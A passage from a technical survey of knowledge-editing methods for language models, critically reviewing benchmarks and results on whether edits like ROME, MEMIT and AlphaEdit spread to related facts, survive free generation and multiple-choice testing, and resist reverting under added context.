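| Popular | Unaffected facts about the subject | 20.6 | 78.0 |

LLaMA could draw many of these inferences when it read the fact, so the edit accounts for much of the failure. Editing also damaged facts that should not have changed. After ROME changed one fact about a popular subject, LLaMA got only a fifth of the unaffected facts about that subject right, although it had known all of them before (last row).

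However, the prompt gives the model an advantage on the alias question, the reversed question and the one about Paisley Park Records, because it contains the answers and the model can copy them. The model can't copy the answer to the question about professions, so GPT-3's scores of 83 to 100 percent on it with the fact in the prompt are good evidence of inference. Smaller models were less consistent. On recent facts, LLaMA scored 74.8 percent with the prompt and 47.8 percent with ROME, but GPT-NeoX did better with ROME (54.3 percent) than with the prompt (29.0 percent).

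Cohen and colleagues also read 200 of LLaMA's wrong answers after ROME edits. The model gave the old answer in only 20.5 percent. In 45 percent it avoided answering, with words such as "unknown" or "a mystery", and in the rest it gave another wrong answer or wrote unrelated text. If the edits had only failed to change related facts, the model would have kept giving the old answers.

### Questions that chain several facts

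*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) focuses on questions that require a chain of two to four facts. Answering "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" requires knowing who the prime minister is and who that person's spouse is. After an edit changes the prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer should no longer be Carrie Johnson. Some chains contain several edits. For example, one edit makes James Watt the creator of the film WALL-E, and another moves the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing. The question asks in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters, so the correct answer changes from Emeryville to Beijing.

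The researchers kept only chains whose original facts GPT-J could recall one at a time. They asked each question in three wordings and counted a success if the model answered at least one correctly. The scores below are for false edits. For the unedited models, they show how often the model gave the original answer.

| Model | Editor | Recalls every fact in the chain (%) | Answers the chained question (%) | Answers it step by step (%) |
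|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| GPT-J | MEND | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | None | 62.4 | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | ROME | 92.1 | 6.9 | 12.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | MEMIT | 84.4 | 4.9 | 6.7 |

After editing with MEMIT, GPT-J could recite every link in 91 percent of chains but answered only 7 percent of the chained questions. That is far below the unedited model's 40.5 percent, which is the fair comparison because GPT-J often failed to combine facts it knew separately even before editing. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the editing methods are "hard coding" facts into the model rather than integrating them.

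Their second data set, which contains 1,868 questions affected by real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, supports this but adds a complication. When GPT-J had to answer directly, ROME and MEMIT both scored 0.3 percent. When it wrote out its steps, ROME rose to 11.3 percent and MEND to 38.2, not far below the unedited model's 46.8. Writing "The British Prime Minister is Rishi Sunak" puts the edited fact into the text, where the next step can use it. The edit can therefore help with reasoning, but the model seems to need to state the new fact before using it.

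Zhong and colleagues' method, MeLLo, stores edits as sentences outside the model. The model splits a question into smaller ones and answers the first, and MeLLo then looks up the most similar stored edit. If that edit contradicts the answer, the model corrects its answer before going on. On the real changes, GPT-J scored 85.9 percent when the memory held only one question's edit, but 30.7 percent when it held the edits for all 1,868 questions. GPT-3.5 fell only from 91.1 to 85.5 percent. These models could reason from a new fact when MeLLo gave them the relevant edit at the step where they needed it.

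Whether the edit changes the first or second link of a two-step question may matter too. If it changes the second, the question doesn't name the edited subject, as with Paisley Park Records. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore scores first-link and second-link edits to GPT-J separately.

### Five probes on newer models

The models in these early tests are now very old. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRANE*, ran similar tests on newer models that take both images and text. An edit might change what Qwen2.5-VL-7B calls the building in a photograph. Five probes then move further and further from the edited question:

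1. The edited question itself.
2. The same question in other words.
3. The same question with a different photograph of the same thing.
4. The question of what the picture shows, after an edit that consists of a two-sentence description instead of a bare name.
5. A question about an attribute in that description, such as a location or date, that doesn't name the thing.

A judge model checked whether each answer matched the edit and, when the edited model wrote out its reasoning, whether that reasoning relied on the edit. LoRA is a simpler form of fine-tuning that AdaLoRA builds on, and IKE puts the new fact into the prompt.

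| Method on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Edited question (%) | Reworded (%) | New photograph (%) | Name after description (%) | Attribute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 78.4 | 80.6 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 83.7 |
| LoRA | 93.8 | 96.7 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 81.4 |
| GRACE | 91.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| IKE | 21.8 | 21.3 | 23.7 | 54.6 | 89.3 |

GRACE again recognized little beyond the exact input. Surprisingly, IKE did best on what should be the hardest probe. Huang and colleagues caution against taking this as a sign of deep understanding, because the description in the prompt already contains the attribute and the model can copy it.

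The researchers take the steady scores of fine-tuning and LoRA as evidence that these methods really change the model's knowledge, but a similar objection applies. If the methods trained on the same two-sentence description, a model could answer the attribute question by repeating a sentence it had learned. The objection also applies to the researchers' own method, CRANE, which retrieves the edit and places it in the prompt of a specially trained Qwen2.5-VL. CRANE scores 91.1 percent on the attribute probe.

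Chained questions are harder to answer by copying. The researchers checked whether a model used the edited entity as a step in its reasoning. Models edited with GRACE, IKE or a third editor, LiveEdit, did so in at most 0.4 percent of cases. When the image contradicted the edit, fine-tuned Qwen used the new entity in 62.5 percent of cases and relied on the image in 26 percent. CRANE used the new entity in 96.9 percent of such cases, but its final answer was correct in only 40.8 percent.

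Editing can also damage the written reasoning that helped in *MQuAKE*. Vision-R1, another 7-billion-parameter model, normally writes its reasoning in a fixed format before answering. After fine-tuning or LoRA edits, none of its outputs kept that format.

### New words and new definitions

An edit can also concern what a word means. In *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave models a one-sentence definition of something absent from their training data and tested what the models could infer from it. One definition describes *Dracula* as a horror television serial. The model then has to complete "Dracula makes me feel" with "scared" rather than options such as "athletic" or "brave".

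A second test measured perplexity on sentences from Wikipedia with a few words removed. Perplexity is lower when the model gives the missing words a higher probability. A third test used only sentences whose missing words appear in the definition. These are the results for GPT-Neo, which has 1.3 billion parameters.

| Method | Multiple choice (% correct) | Wikipedia sentences (perplexity) | Missing words in definition (perplexity) |
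|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 38.8 | 21.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 57.7 | 36.8 | 12.1 |
| MEND | 41.8 | 48.6 | 12.6 |
| Definition in prompt | 60.0 | 22.5 | 3.2 |
| Another entity's definition in prompt | 27.7 | 55.1 | 35.7 |

Fine-tuning did nearly as well as putting the definition in the prompt on the multiple-choice test, but 92 of that test's 170 answers appear in the definitions. Only 29 of 1,000 do in the Wikipedia test, which uses general sentences. There, fine-tuning lowered perplexity by 5 percent, while putting the definition in the prompt lowered it by 42 percent, so the definition contained information that the model could use. On sentences whose missing words came from the definition, fine-tuning lowered perplexity by 43 percent. MEND also lowered perplexity on these sentences but raised it on the general ones. These results are close to what lexical substitution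 predicts, since the training mainly raised the probability of the definition's words.

In *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) changed the definitions of words that models already knew, replacing each with another concept's definition. If "publisher" came to mean "very tall building", for example, Victoria University Press should no longer count as a publisher. Their benchmark, ConceptEdit, has 452 concepts and 8,767 instances.

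The first column of figures below shows how accurately the model predicted each token of the new definition from the words before it. The second shows the net share of instances that the model stopped assigning to the concept. Both cover edits whose new definition came from an unrelated category.

| Model | Method | New definition (%) | Instances removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 0.4 |
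| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | ROME | 91.8 | 34.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | MEMIT | 90.9 | 35.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Definition in prompt | 88.7 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | ROME | 96.6 | 11.1 |
| Mistral-7B | MEMIT | 95.3 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Definition in prompt | 90.2 | 0.2 |

Fine-tuned LLaMA is about the clearest case of lexical substitution in these experiments. It could reproduce the new definition perfectly, and when it wrote definitions freely, GPT-4 judged 366 of them closer to the new meaning and 71 closer to the old. But it still sorted instances almost exactly as it had before the edit.

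ROME and MEMIT look better, but the measure doesn't show whether they changed the concept or damaged it. It only checks whether the model has stopped treating Victoria University Press as a publisher, which could also happen if the edit had garbled the word "publisher". Testing whether the model now counts the Empire State Building as a publisher would distinguish the two. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) applied ROME to the same data with LLaMA-2 7B and likewise found that it mainly changed the definition without properly changing which instances belong to the concept. Performance was already very low after 100 edits, though ROME still did fairly well on ordinary facts after that many.

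The failure isn't specific to edits, because both models also removed almost no instances in the baseline, where the prompt gave them the new definition. They may have been unable to apply the redefinition, or they may have interpreted the question as being about the word's ordinary meaning.

Unedited models can also fail to apply the definitions they learned in ordinary training. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) documents models that correctly answer questions normally taken as proof of understanding, such as a request to define a concept, without grasping the concept. If a model can define a sonnet but can't reliably recognize one, it probably won't reliably apply an edited definition either. A fair test of an edited definition therefore needs a comparison with unedited ones, as with negated questions.

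### Changes that spread too far

ROME's damage to other facts about the same subject is easier to study with artificial facts. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, generated random networks of 200 entities linked by 50 relations and trained small GPT-2-style models only on these. Because the networks are random, knowing one fact about an entity barely helps predict its others, so nearly every change beyond the edited fact is an error.

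After a ROME edit, the models kept at least 99 percent of facts that shared only the edited relation. They kept far fewer facts about the edited subject, at most 57 percent and only 17 percent in a model with 24 layers. This fits the way ROME works, because the subject came first in every training sentence, so it always produced the same key. The facts that changed also tended to have relations whose internal representations resembled that of the edited relation.

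In networks where a few entities have most of the links, as in the real world, editing a subject with more links tended to do more damage (the correlation was between 0.82 and 0.94). This may help explain why, in RippleEdits, LLaMA lost more facts that the edit shouldn't have changed when the subject was popular than when it was chosen at random.

In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters. They arranged facts in a hierarchy, with questions ranging from broad ("What is the DNA double helix?") to specific ("When was double helix discovered?"). They applied AlphaEdit at each level with up to 10,000 training examples and compared it with an unlearning method, which aims to remove or redirect what a model knows.

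Editing tended to alter related facts that should have stayed the same, while unlearning tended to change too few related facts. On open-ended questions, 35 percent of the recorded failures for editing involved changes that spread too far, compared with 15 percent for unlearning. Contradictions were involved in 30 percent of the failures for editing and 12 percent for unlearning. Reversed questions also exposed contradictions. As training examples were added, answers about the edited relation stopped improving or got worse, while answers to the reversed question still gave the old fact.

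The details are less reliable than the general pattern. Luo and colleagues say in one place that the spreading is worst when they edit broad concepts and in another that it is worst lower in the hierarchy. Most of their tests are multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. Accuracy for the Llama 3 models is mostly between 15 and 35 percent, and in one comparison the best reported result, from editing Llama 3-8B with ten examples, is 25 percent. Differences of a few points around that level are weak evidence of how knowledge spreads.

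### When it is unclear what should change

All these tests depend on someone knowing the right answers after the edit. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* questions whether anyone does, using the example of an edit that makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots. Both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the edit doesn't specify which. Even a small edit, such as one saying that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, doesn't specify the new address.

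This difficulty arises in RippleEdits' example of an edit that makes Carminowe Prince's sibling. The paper's illustration keeps Prince's mother the same, but one of the benchmark's rules for generating questions gives a person the same mother as their sibling, which would replace Prince's mother with Carminowe's. Carminowe might just as well acquire Prince's mother, or the two might be half-brothers with different mothers.

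How a rational agent should respond to a new claim also depends on its other beliefs and the claim's source. A test edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source or evidence. A person might reasonably doubt it, but to pass the test, a model must accept it and revise its other beliefs to fit.

To get a definite standard, the paper's researchers built an artificial world and computed what an ideal Bayesian agent would believe in it. Such an agent holds each belief with a certain probability and updates it according to the evidence. In this world a person's school affects their likely occupation, so the agent calculates

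P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

where the sum runs over all the schools the person might have attended. Suppose that 70 percent of people from school A become architects, but only 10 percent of people from school B. If the agent is 95 percent sure that someone attended A and otherwise assumes B, the probability that she is an architect is 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.67. If an edit makes it 95 percent sure of B instead, the probability falls to 0.13.

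The researchers trained a model with 83 million parameters on sentences about this world and edited it with a small LoRA update. They then tested edits that should also change the answer to a second question. For example, a new school might change a person's likely occupation. The model always gave the edited answer, but it matched the agent's new answer to the second question only 1 percent of the time. It also did not come to treat the edited sentence as true when the sentence ended in "is true". This second failure is weaker evidence, because the small model had apparently never learned what words such as "not" and "or" mean.

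The 1 percent figure depends on the choice of agent. In one example, the edit changes the school that the writer Grace Stone Coates attended, and the agent changes her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. That would be correct if occupations depended only on schools. But someone who learned that a well-known producer had attended a different university would still believe that she made films, and a model would be right to do the same.

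Even where the correct answer is certain, a failure can have several causes. The editing method may have failed, or the model may have been inconsistent before the edit. The model may also imitate the many people who wrote its training text and have no single set of beliefs to revise, so an edit might change its answers in one context but not in another.

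## Whether the new answer survives a different way of asking

An edited model can contradict itself even about the edited fact. It may write the new answer to an open question but pick the old one from a list. To measure how often this happens, researchers must first decide what counts as writing the new answer. The usual scoring method is too lenient because it gives the model part of that answer.

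### How teacher forcing raises scores

A language model normally continues an answer from the words it has already written. Under teacher forcing, the scoring program supplies the correct earlier tokens at each step, regardless of what the model would have written. Suppose an edit is meant to change the model's answer to "Who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene?" from "Aubert" to "John Russell Hind", but it fails and the model still answers "Aubert". Suppose also that each word in these names is one token.

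| Step | Supplied after the question | Model's next token | Correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Aubert | John |
| 2 | John | Russell | Russell |
| 3 | John Russell | Hind | Hind |

The failed edit scores two out of three. Let x be the question, y the correct answer and ŷ the model's own output. At position j, the model picks the most probable token given x and y₁ … yⱼ₋₁ under teacher forcing, and given x and ŷ₁ … ŷⱼ₋₁ under free generation. Teacher forcing also fixes the answer's length, since scoring stops after the third token.

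Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such scoring matters. They collected 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering sets and made single edits to correct answers that each model had got wrong. The usual scoring asked the bare question, used teacher forcing and gave credit for each matching token. Their stricter scoring put a short instruction before the question, let the model write until it stopped by itself, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the whole answer. For Llama-2-7b-chat, the average score across six editing methods was 96.8 percent under the usual scoring and 38.5 percent under the stricter scoring.

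To find the cause, they changed one part of the scoring at a time on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8b. All scores below include the instruction. WISE is a method that keeps edits in a side memory and routes each question to either that memory or the main one.

| Editor | Teacher forcing, token match (%) | Free generation cut at target length, token match (%) | Same, whole answer judged (%) | Free generation with natural stop, judged (%) |
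|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 93.7 | 80.0 | 75.1 | 52.8 |
| ROME | 93.0 | 85.1 | 78.3 | 55.6 |
| MEMIT | 90.7 | 78.6 | 70.4 | 52.9 |
| GRACE | 41.2 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 83.8 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 10.8 |

Removing the supplied tokens lowered the scores of fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT by 8 to 14 points, and letting the model decide where to stop lowered them by another 18 to 23. On the bare question, which matches the edit prompt exactly, fine-tuning scored 100 percent with or without teacher forcing, but only 20.2 percent when the model had to decide where to stop.

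Some of these failures are weak evidence of what the model learned. One edited model correctly answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" but then kept repeating the name, which the judge was instructed to mark as incorrect. Other answers were wrong in substance, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Yang and colleagues don't report how many failures were of each kind, so 38.5 percent is a fair estimate of how useful the edits were but probably underestimates how many new answers the model had learned. After 1,000 successive edits, fine-tuning still scored 23 to 53 percent across three models, and no other editor exceeded 20 percent.

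*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) reports a similar gap for AlphaEdit. After successive edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit scored 91.2 percent with teacher forcing and 60.4 percent with free generation. Teacher forcing doesn't account for the whole gap, because the free-generation test also turned the edit's unfinished sentence into a chat question. In that format a model can decline to answer, as the model edited with AlphaEdit did when it replied that it had no information on the film director Frank R. Strayer.

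### Writing the new answer and choosing it

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, compared free generation with a direct choice between the old and new answers. They edited 1,000 facts from the ZsRE data set into Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each fact, the unedited model first gave an answer and wrote passages supporting it. They kept the fact only if the model gave the same answer after reading those passages. The edit then replaced the model's answer with the data set's reference answer, so these edits mostly correct mistakes, unlike the deliberately false edits in many other tests.

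They tested AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit, an editor from some of the same researchers that needs no training of its own. Their first new measure, the likelihood margin, compares the probabilities of the two answers in the edited model:

margin = log P(new answer | question) − log P(old answer | question)

The margin averaged 14.40 for AlphaEdit, 8.17 for RLEdit and 2.95 for UltraEdit. With natural logarithms, a margin of 2.95 means the new answer is about 19 times as probable as the old one, and 14.40 means it is about 1.8 million times as probable. On rephrased questions, the margins fell to 10.94, 6.65 and 0.99.

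The second measure is a multiple-choice question. The model replies with a letter to choose between the old answer and the new one, and one version adds the option "I am uncertain / not sure". Gu and colleagues call it surface compliance when a model generates the new answer but doesn't choose it.

| Editor | Teacher forcing (%) | Free generation, exact match (%) | Free generation, judged by a model (%) | Chooses the new answer (%) |
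|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 37.3 |

RLEdit raised the exact-match generation score by 54 points but the choice score by only 8. UltraEdit raised them by 40 and 4 points, respectively. If both columns cover the same facts, at least 30.6 percent of RLEdit's facts (72.5 − 41.9) and at least 21.2 percent of UltraEdit's must show surface compliance. AlphaEdit's share could be zero and can't exceed 20.6 percent, the share of facts for which the model didn't choose the new answer.

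One of the paper's charts seems to contradict these figures by showing RLEdit and UltraEdit below the unedited model, probably because the chart covers fewer facts. According to an appendix, results not split by outcome, like those in this chart, come only from facts where the model failed to generate the new answer but did choose it. That wording can't be quite right, since it would put every bar at 100 percent, but it does indicate that the chart leaves out some of the 1,000 facts. The rates in the table appear to cover them all. On either set of figures, the two editors did little to make the model choose the new answer.

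AlphaEdit largely passes this test, so not every editor fails it. But AlphaEdit also disturbs unrelated knowledge. The log-probability of the model's original answers to unrelated questions shifted by 6.32 on average, compared with 4.71 for RLEdit and 2.46 for UltraEdit. AlphaEdit's scores on general benchmarks also fell steadily as the number of edits rose to 20,000. Passing this test doesn't guarantee passing other tests of meaning, since Llama with AlphaEdit usually ignored "not" in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

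Teacher forcing can make an edit look much more successful than it is. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, UltraEdit scored 74.2 percent with teacher forcing and 23.3 percent without it, while the unedited model scored 13.2 percent without it. The likelihood margin was −7.28, so on average the old answer was still more than a thousand times as probable as the new one.

### Adding a passage to the question

Gu and colleagues then placed short passages before the multiple-choice question, each about 60 words long. There were four kinds:

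- a passage by the unedited model in support of its old answer;
- a passage by another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, in support of the new answer;
- a passage on an unrelated subject;
- a passage in support of a third answer that contradicts both. For 14 Irene, it credits the discovery to Karl Ludwig Harding.

The table shows how often Llama chose the new answer.

| Editor | No passage (%) | Unrelated (%) | Supports old answer (%) | Supports new answer (%) | Supports third answer (%) |
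|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 17.6 | 14.0 | 88.5 | 31.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 69.4 | 5.9 | 93.5 | 53.6 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 21.9 | 15.9 | 89.1 | 36.6 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 20.0 | 14.5 | 88.9 | 30.1 |

With AlphaEdit, a single passage supporting the old answer nearly eliminated the effect of the edit. But the prompt instructs the model to use "the given information" along with its own knowledge, so following the passage is reasonable. Even the unedited model, which had learned the old answer in ordinary training, chose the new answer 88.5 percent of the time after reading a passage that supported it.

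Gu and colleagues conclude that editing makes models more sensitive to passages supporting either answer, whether or not the edit succeeded. Their evidence is a chart limited to cases of surface compliance, and the table supports the conclusion only for AlphaEdit. A passage for the old answer cut AlphaEdit's rate of new answers by 93 percent. It cut the other two editors' rates by 61 and 62 percent, hardly more than the 58 percent for the unedited model. A passage for the new answer raised the unedited model's rate by 55 points, more than it raised any editor's. Still, AlphaEdit's model followed the passage more often than the unedited model did, whichever answer the passage supported.

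The unrelated passages contain no information about the fact, yet they roughly halved the rate for the unedited model and two of the editors. AlphaEdit's rate fell by only 10 points, which Gu and colleagues take as a sign of successful editing.

They call the response to the third kind of answer "cognitive deadlock", because edited models more often chose "uncertain" when it was available. But that may be the sensible choice, since the answer in the passage wasn't on the list and a reader who believed the passage would also have had to reject both names.

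### Editing the same facts three times

A fact that has changed once may change again, or an editor may need to undo a mistake. Gu and colleagues tested repeated edits in three rounds. The first put in the reference answers, the second replaced them with false ones, and the third restored the reference answers. Without a passage, the model chose the answer from the latest round at these rates.

| Editor | First round (%) | Second round (%) | Third round (%) |
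|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 8.4 | 27.8 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 8.0 | 34.2 |

The second round is hard to interpret because its targets were false. The unedited model chose the reference answers a third of the time, perhaps because it recognized some of them as true. Gu and colleagues don't report how often it would have chosen the false ones, so 8 percent could be a decline or an improvement.

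The first and third rounds have the same targets, so their scores can be compared directly. AlphaEdit scored 23 points lower in the third round than in the first, and RLEdit scored 14 points lower, which left RLEdit below the unedited model. Gu and colleagues attribute these drops to conflicting edits that leave lasting residues and "permanently diminish the reversibility" of what the model stores.

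The rates with added passages don't fit such a strong conclusion. AlphaEdit did better in the third round than in the first with three of the four kinds of passage. Its rate rose from 5.9 to 13.5 percent with a passage for the old answer, from 93.5 to 96.0 with one for the new answer, and from 53.6 to 60.8 with one for a third answer. With an unrelated passage, it fell by only 5 points. The model had also received three times as many edits by the third round, and AlphaEdit degrades as edits accumulate even when they don't conflict. Comparing three rounds on the same 1,000 facts with 3,000 edits to different facts would separate the effect of conflicting edits from the effect of more edits, but the study doesn't make this comparison.

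### Does failing to choose an answer mean failing to learn it?

Gu and colleagues infer from surface compliance that an edit hasn't changed what the model stores. But unedited models also generate answers that conflict with their own judgments of what is correct, which *RankAlign* (2025) calls the generator-validator gap. Some of this gap is harmless. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) points out that generation also depends on how common a phrase is, so a model may write "heart attack" much more often than a rarer synonym while accepting both as correct.

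A fair baseline is how often the unedited model chooses its own answers. The test used 1,000 facts on which the model had kept to its original answer after reading its own passages. Yet it chose the new answer 33.7 percent of the time, which leaves at most 66.3 percent for its own. By the same standard, about a third of what the model learned in ordinary training would count as surface compliance, or more if it sometimes chose "uncertain". Some of these choices may reflect partial knowledge of the right answer. Even so, AlphaEdit's 79.4 percent looks better against this baseline than against a perfect score, and RLEdit's 41.9 percent still looks poor.

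The order of the options could also affect the results. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) found that models favour particular option letters and, less regularly, particular positions. Small models are especially unstable. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) rotated the four options in questions from MMLU, a broad exam. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed its answer on 54.7 percent of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B on 31.2 percent, compared with 20.3 percent for GPT-4.1 mini.

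Gu and colleagues tested whether the order of the options mattered, but only on the unedited model. Across three wordings of the prompt, the model chose the new answer an average of 40.7 percent of the time when that answer came first and 38.4 percent when it came second. This rules out a strong overall preference for one position, but individual answers may still depend on the order. For example, the model would produce the same two rates if it always took the first option on 30.7 percent of questions and the second on 28.4 percent, always chose the new answer on 10 percent, and always chose the old one on the rest. The order would then decide 59 percent of the answers, even though swapping the options would change the average rate only slightly.

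Edited models may be more vulnerable to the effect of option order. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) studied 41 unedited models and found that order mostly changes the answer when the two leading options are close in probability. A partly successful edit could bring them close by raising the new answer's probability to about that of the old one. The published prompts list the old answer first, so an edited model that leaned toward the first option would seem to have kept its old knowledge.

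The format also affects how often the model chooses the new answer. When "uncertain" was added to the list, the unedited model chose the new answer about 50 percent of the time, though an extra option should, if anything, have made it choose that answer less often. Changing only the prompt moves the unedited model's rate between 33.7 and 51.3 percent. RLEdit's 41.9 percent and UltraEdit's 37.3 percent both fall within that range, so their small gains are weak evidence that they changed the model's choices at all. Multiple-choice scoring may also suit some editors better than others. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) found that it appeared to favour MEMIT on CounterFact.

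General damage is another possible explanation. An edit might store the new answer but damage the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions. Gu and colleagues measured damage but didn't separate it from a failure to learn. Their measurements count against the simplest version of this explanation, because AlphaEdit disturbed unrelated answers most and still scored best on multiple choice. But damage can be specific to a task. Jung and colleagues' editor, GLIME, trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each new fact together with examples of better and worse replies to unrelated chat questions. The edited model generated 83.0 percent of the new answers and chose 63.3 percent of them from four options. When trained without the chat examples, it still generated 82.6 percent but chose only 1.4 percent, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

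The chat examples contained nothing about the edited facts, so the model can't have learned the new answers from them. They may have preserved its ability to answer questions in this format. They may also have changed how the model stored each edit, since both kinds of training ran together. In either case, a model can fail almost completely at choosing answers that it generates easily, and the failure alone doesn't show why.

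The wrong answers a model chooses can help explain why it fails. Jung and colleagues' four options are the old answer, the new one, an unrelated one and "uncertain". A model that has lost the ability to handle such questions should often pick the unrelated answer, while one that has kept its old knowledge should pick the old answer. With GRACE, the model chose the old answer most of the time, as expected from an editor whose stored entries rarely apply beyond the original prompt. With AlphaEdit, it chose the new answer only 43.4 percent of the time and still often chose the old one. That is far below AlphaEdit's 79.4 percent in Gu and colleagues' test, but Jung and colleagues used a later Llama, a longer list and new answers that were false, such as Indonesia for the country where jazz began.

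## What the inside of an edited model shows

A wrong answer shows that an edit failed on some question, but rarely why. The new fact may not have influenced the model's answer at all, or it may have influenced it less than the old fact did. Both cases look the same in the output. To tell them apart, researchers examine the numbers a model computes while producing its answer.

### Reading, swapping and probing hidden states

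The logit lens reads a hidden state as if it came from the last layer. After that layer, a model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. The lens does the same with a hidden state h from any layer:

P(token | h) = softmax(W_U h)

If "London" and "Paris" were the only tokens and scored 2 and 0, the lens would give "London" 88 percent. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) notes that the lens can also be applied separately to what attention and the feed-forward network add to a hidden state. The lens shows which word scores highest at that point. Later layers may still change the state, and a middle layer may hold information in a form that W_U can't decode.

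Swapping activations tests whether a hidden state influences a model's answer. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from one run into the other and checks whether the answer changes. A cruder version sets one component's output to zero.

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states. For a hidden state h, it computes σ(w·h + b), where w and b are learned and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a statement is true. Slocum and colleagues apply such probes to implanted facts. A probe can find information that the logit lens misses, because it learns which direction to read. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), a study of how code models reason, describes two limits of probes. A probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model, so researchers also test whether it can learn arbitrary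 labels. The rest of the model may also be unable to read an answer that a probe can read from a hidden state.

A probe can find information in a hidden state that the model doesn't use. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, and the first encodes a function's current name, but later layers use only the second. A probe would read the name perfectly, yet changing the first number would not change any program the model generates.

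Researchers can easily mistake a change in a model's words for a change in meaning. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) used the logit lens on questions that chain two facts. After edits to the first fact, the median rank of the new linking entity in the last layer improved from 1,072 to 34. The paper presents this as evidence that the new fact has entered the model's reasoning. But the result shows only that the entity's name became more prominent, which would also happen if the model had merely substituted one name for another. A better test would be to swap the hidden state examined with the lens into another run and check whether the final answer changes.

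### Edits that revert when the prompt names the old answer

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, used the lens and activation swapping to study edits that come undone. They call an edit superficial if the edited model f′ gives the new answer o* to an ordinary prompt x but returns to the old answer o when some text a comes first:

f′(x) = o* and f′(a + x) = o

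In their example, an edit changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. Llama-3-8B-Instruct then completes "The President of the United States is" correctly, but goes back to Biden if the prompt begins with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" The researchers used three kinds of context:

- a summary, at most three sentences long, from the Wikipedia article on the old answer;
- the old answer repeated several times;
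- a question that contains the old fact, like the one about Biden.

The passages in Gu and colleagues' multiple-choice test contained arguments for the old answer, so a model had some reason to follow them. These contexts usually offer no such reason. For example, an encyclopedia entry on the French language has no information about which language Danielle Darrieux spoke.

The table shows how often edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the old answer on cases from CounterFact. R-ROME is a later version of ROME.

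| Editor | Wikipedia summary (%) | Repeated answer (%) | Question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.45 | 30.68 | 29.07 |
| MEND | 35.16 | 34.47 | 33.73 |
| ROME | 54.95 | 61.74 | 38.37 |
| R-ROME | 54.95 | 64.39 | 40.48 |
| MEMIT | 52.75 | 40.15 | 37.21 |
| PMET | 70.33 | 66.67 | 39.29 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.53 | 68.18 | 34.52 |

Edits made with AlphaEdit reverted in 72.53 percent of cases when a Wikipedia summary came first, although the method's efficacy score on the same set was 100 percent. Edits did not clearly revert less often in larger models. With the same kind of context, MEMIT edits reverted in 34.52 percent of cases in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 74.21 percent in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

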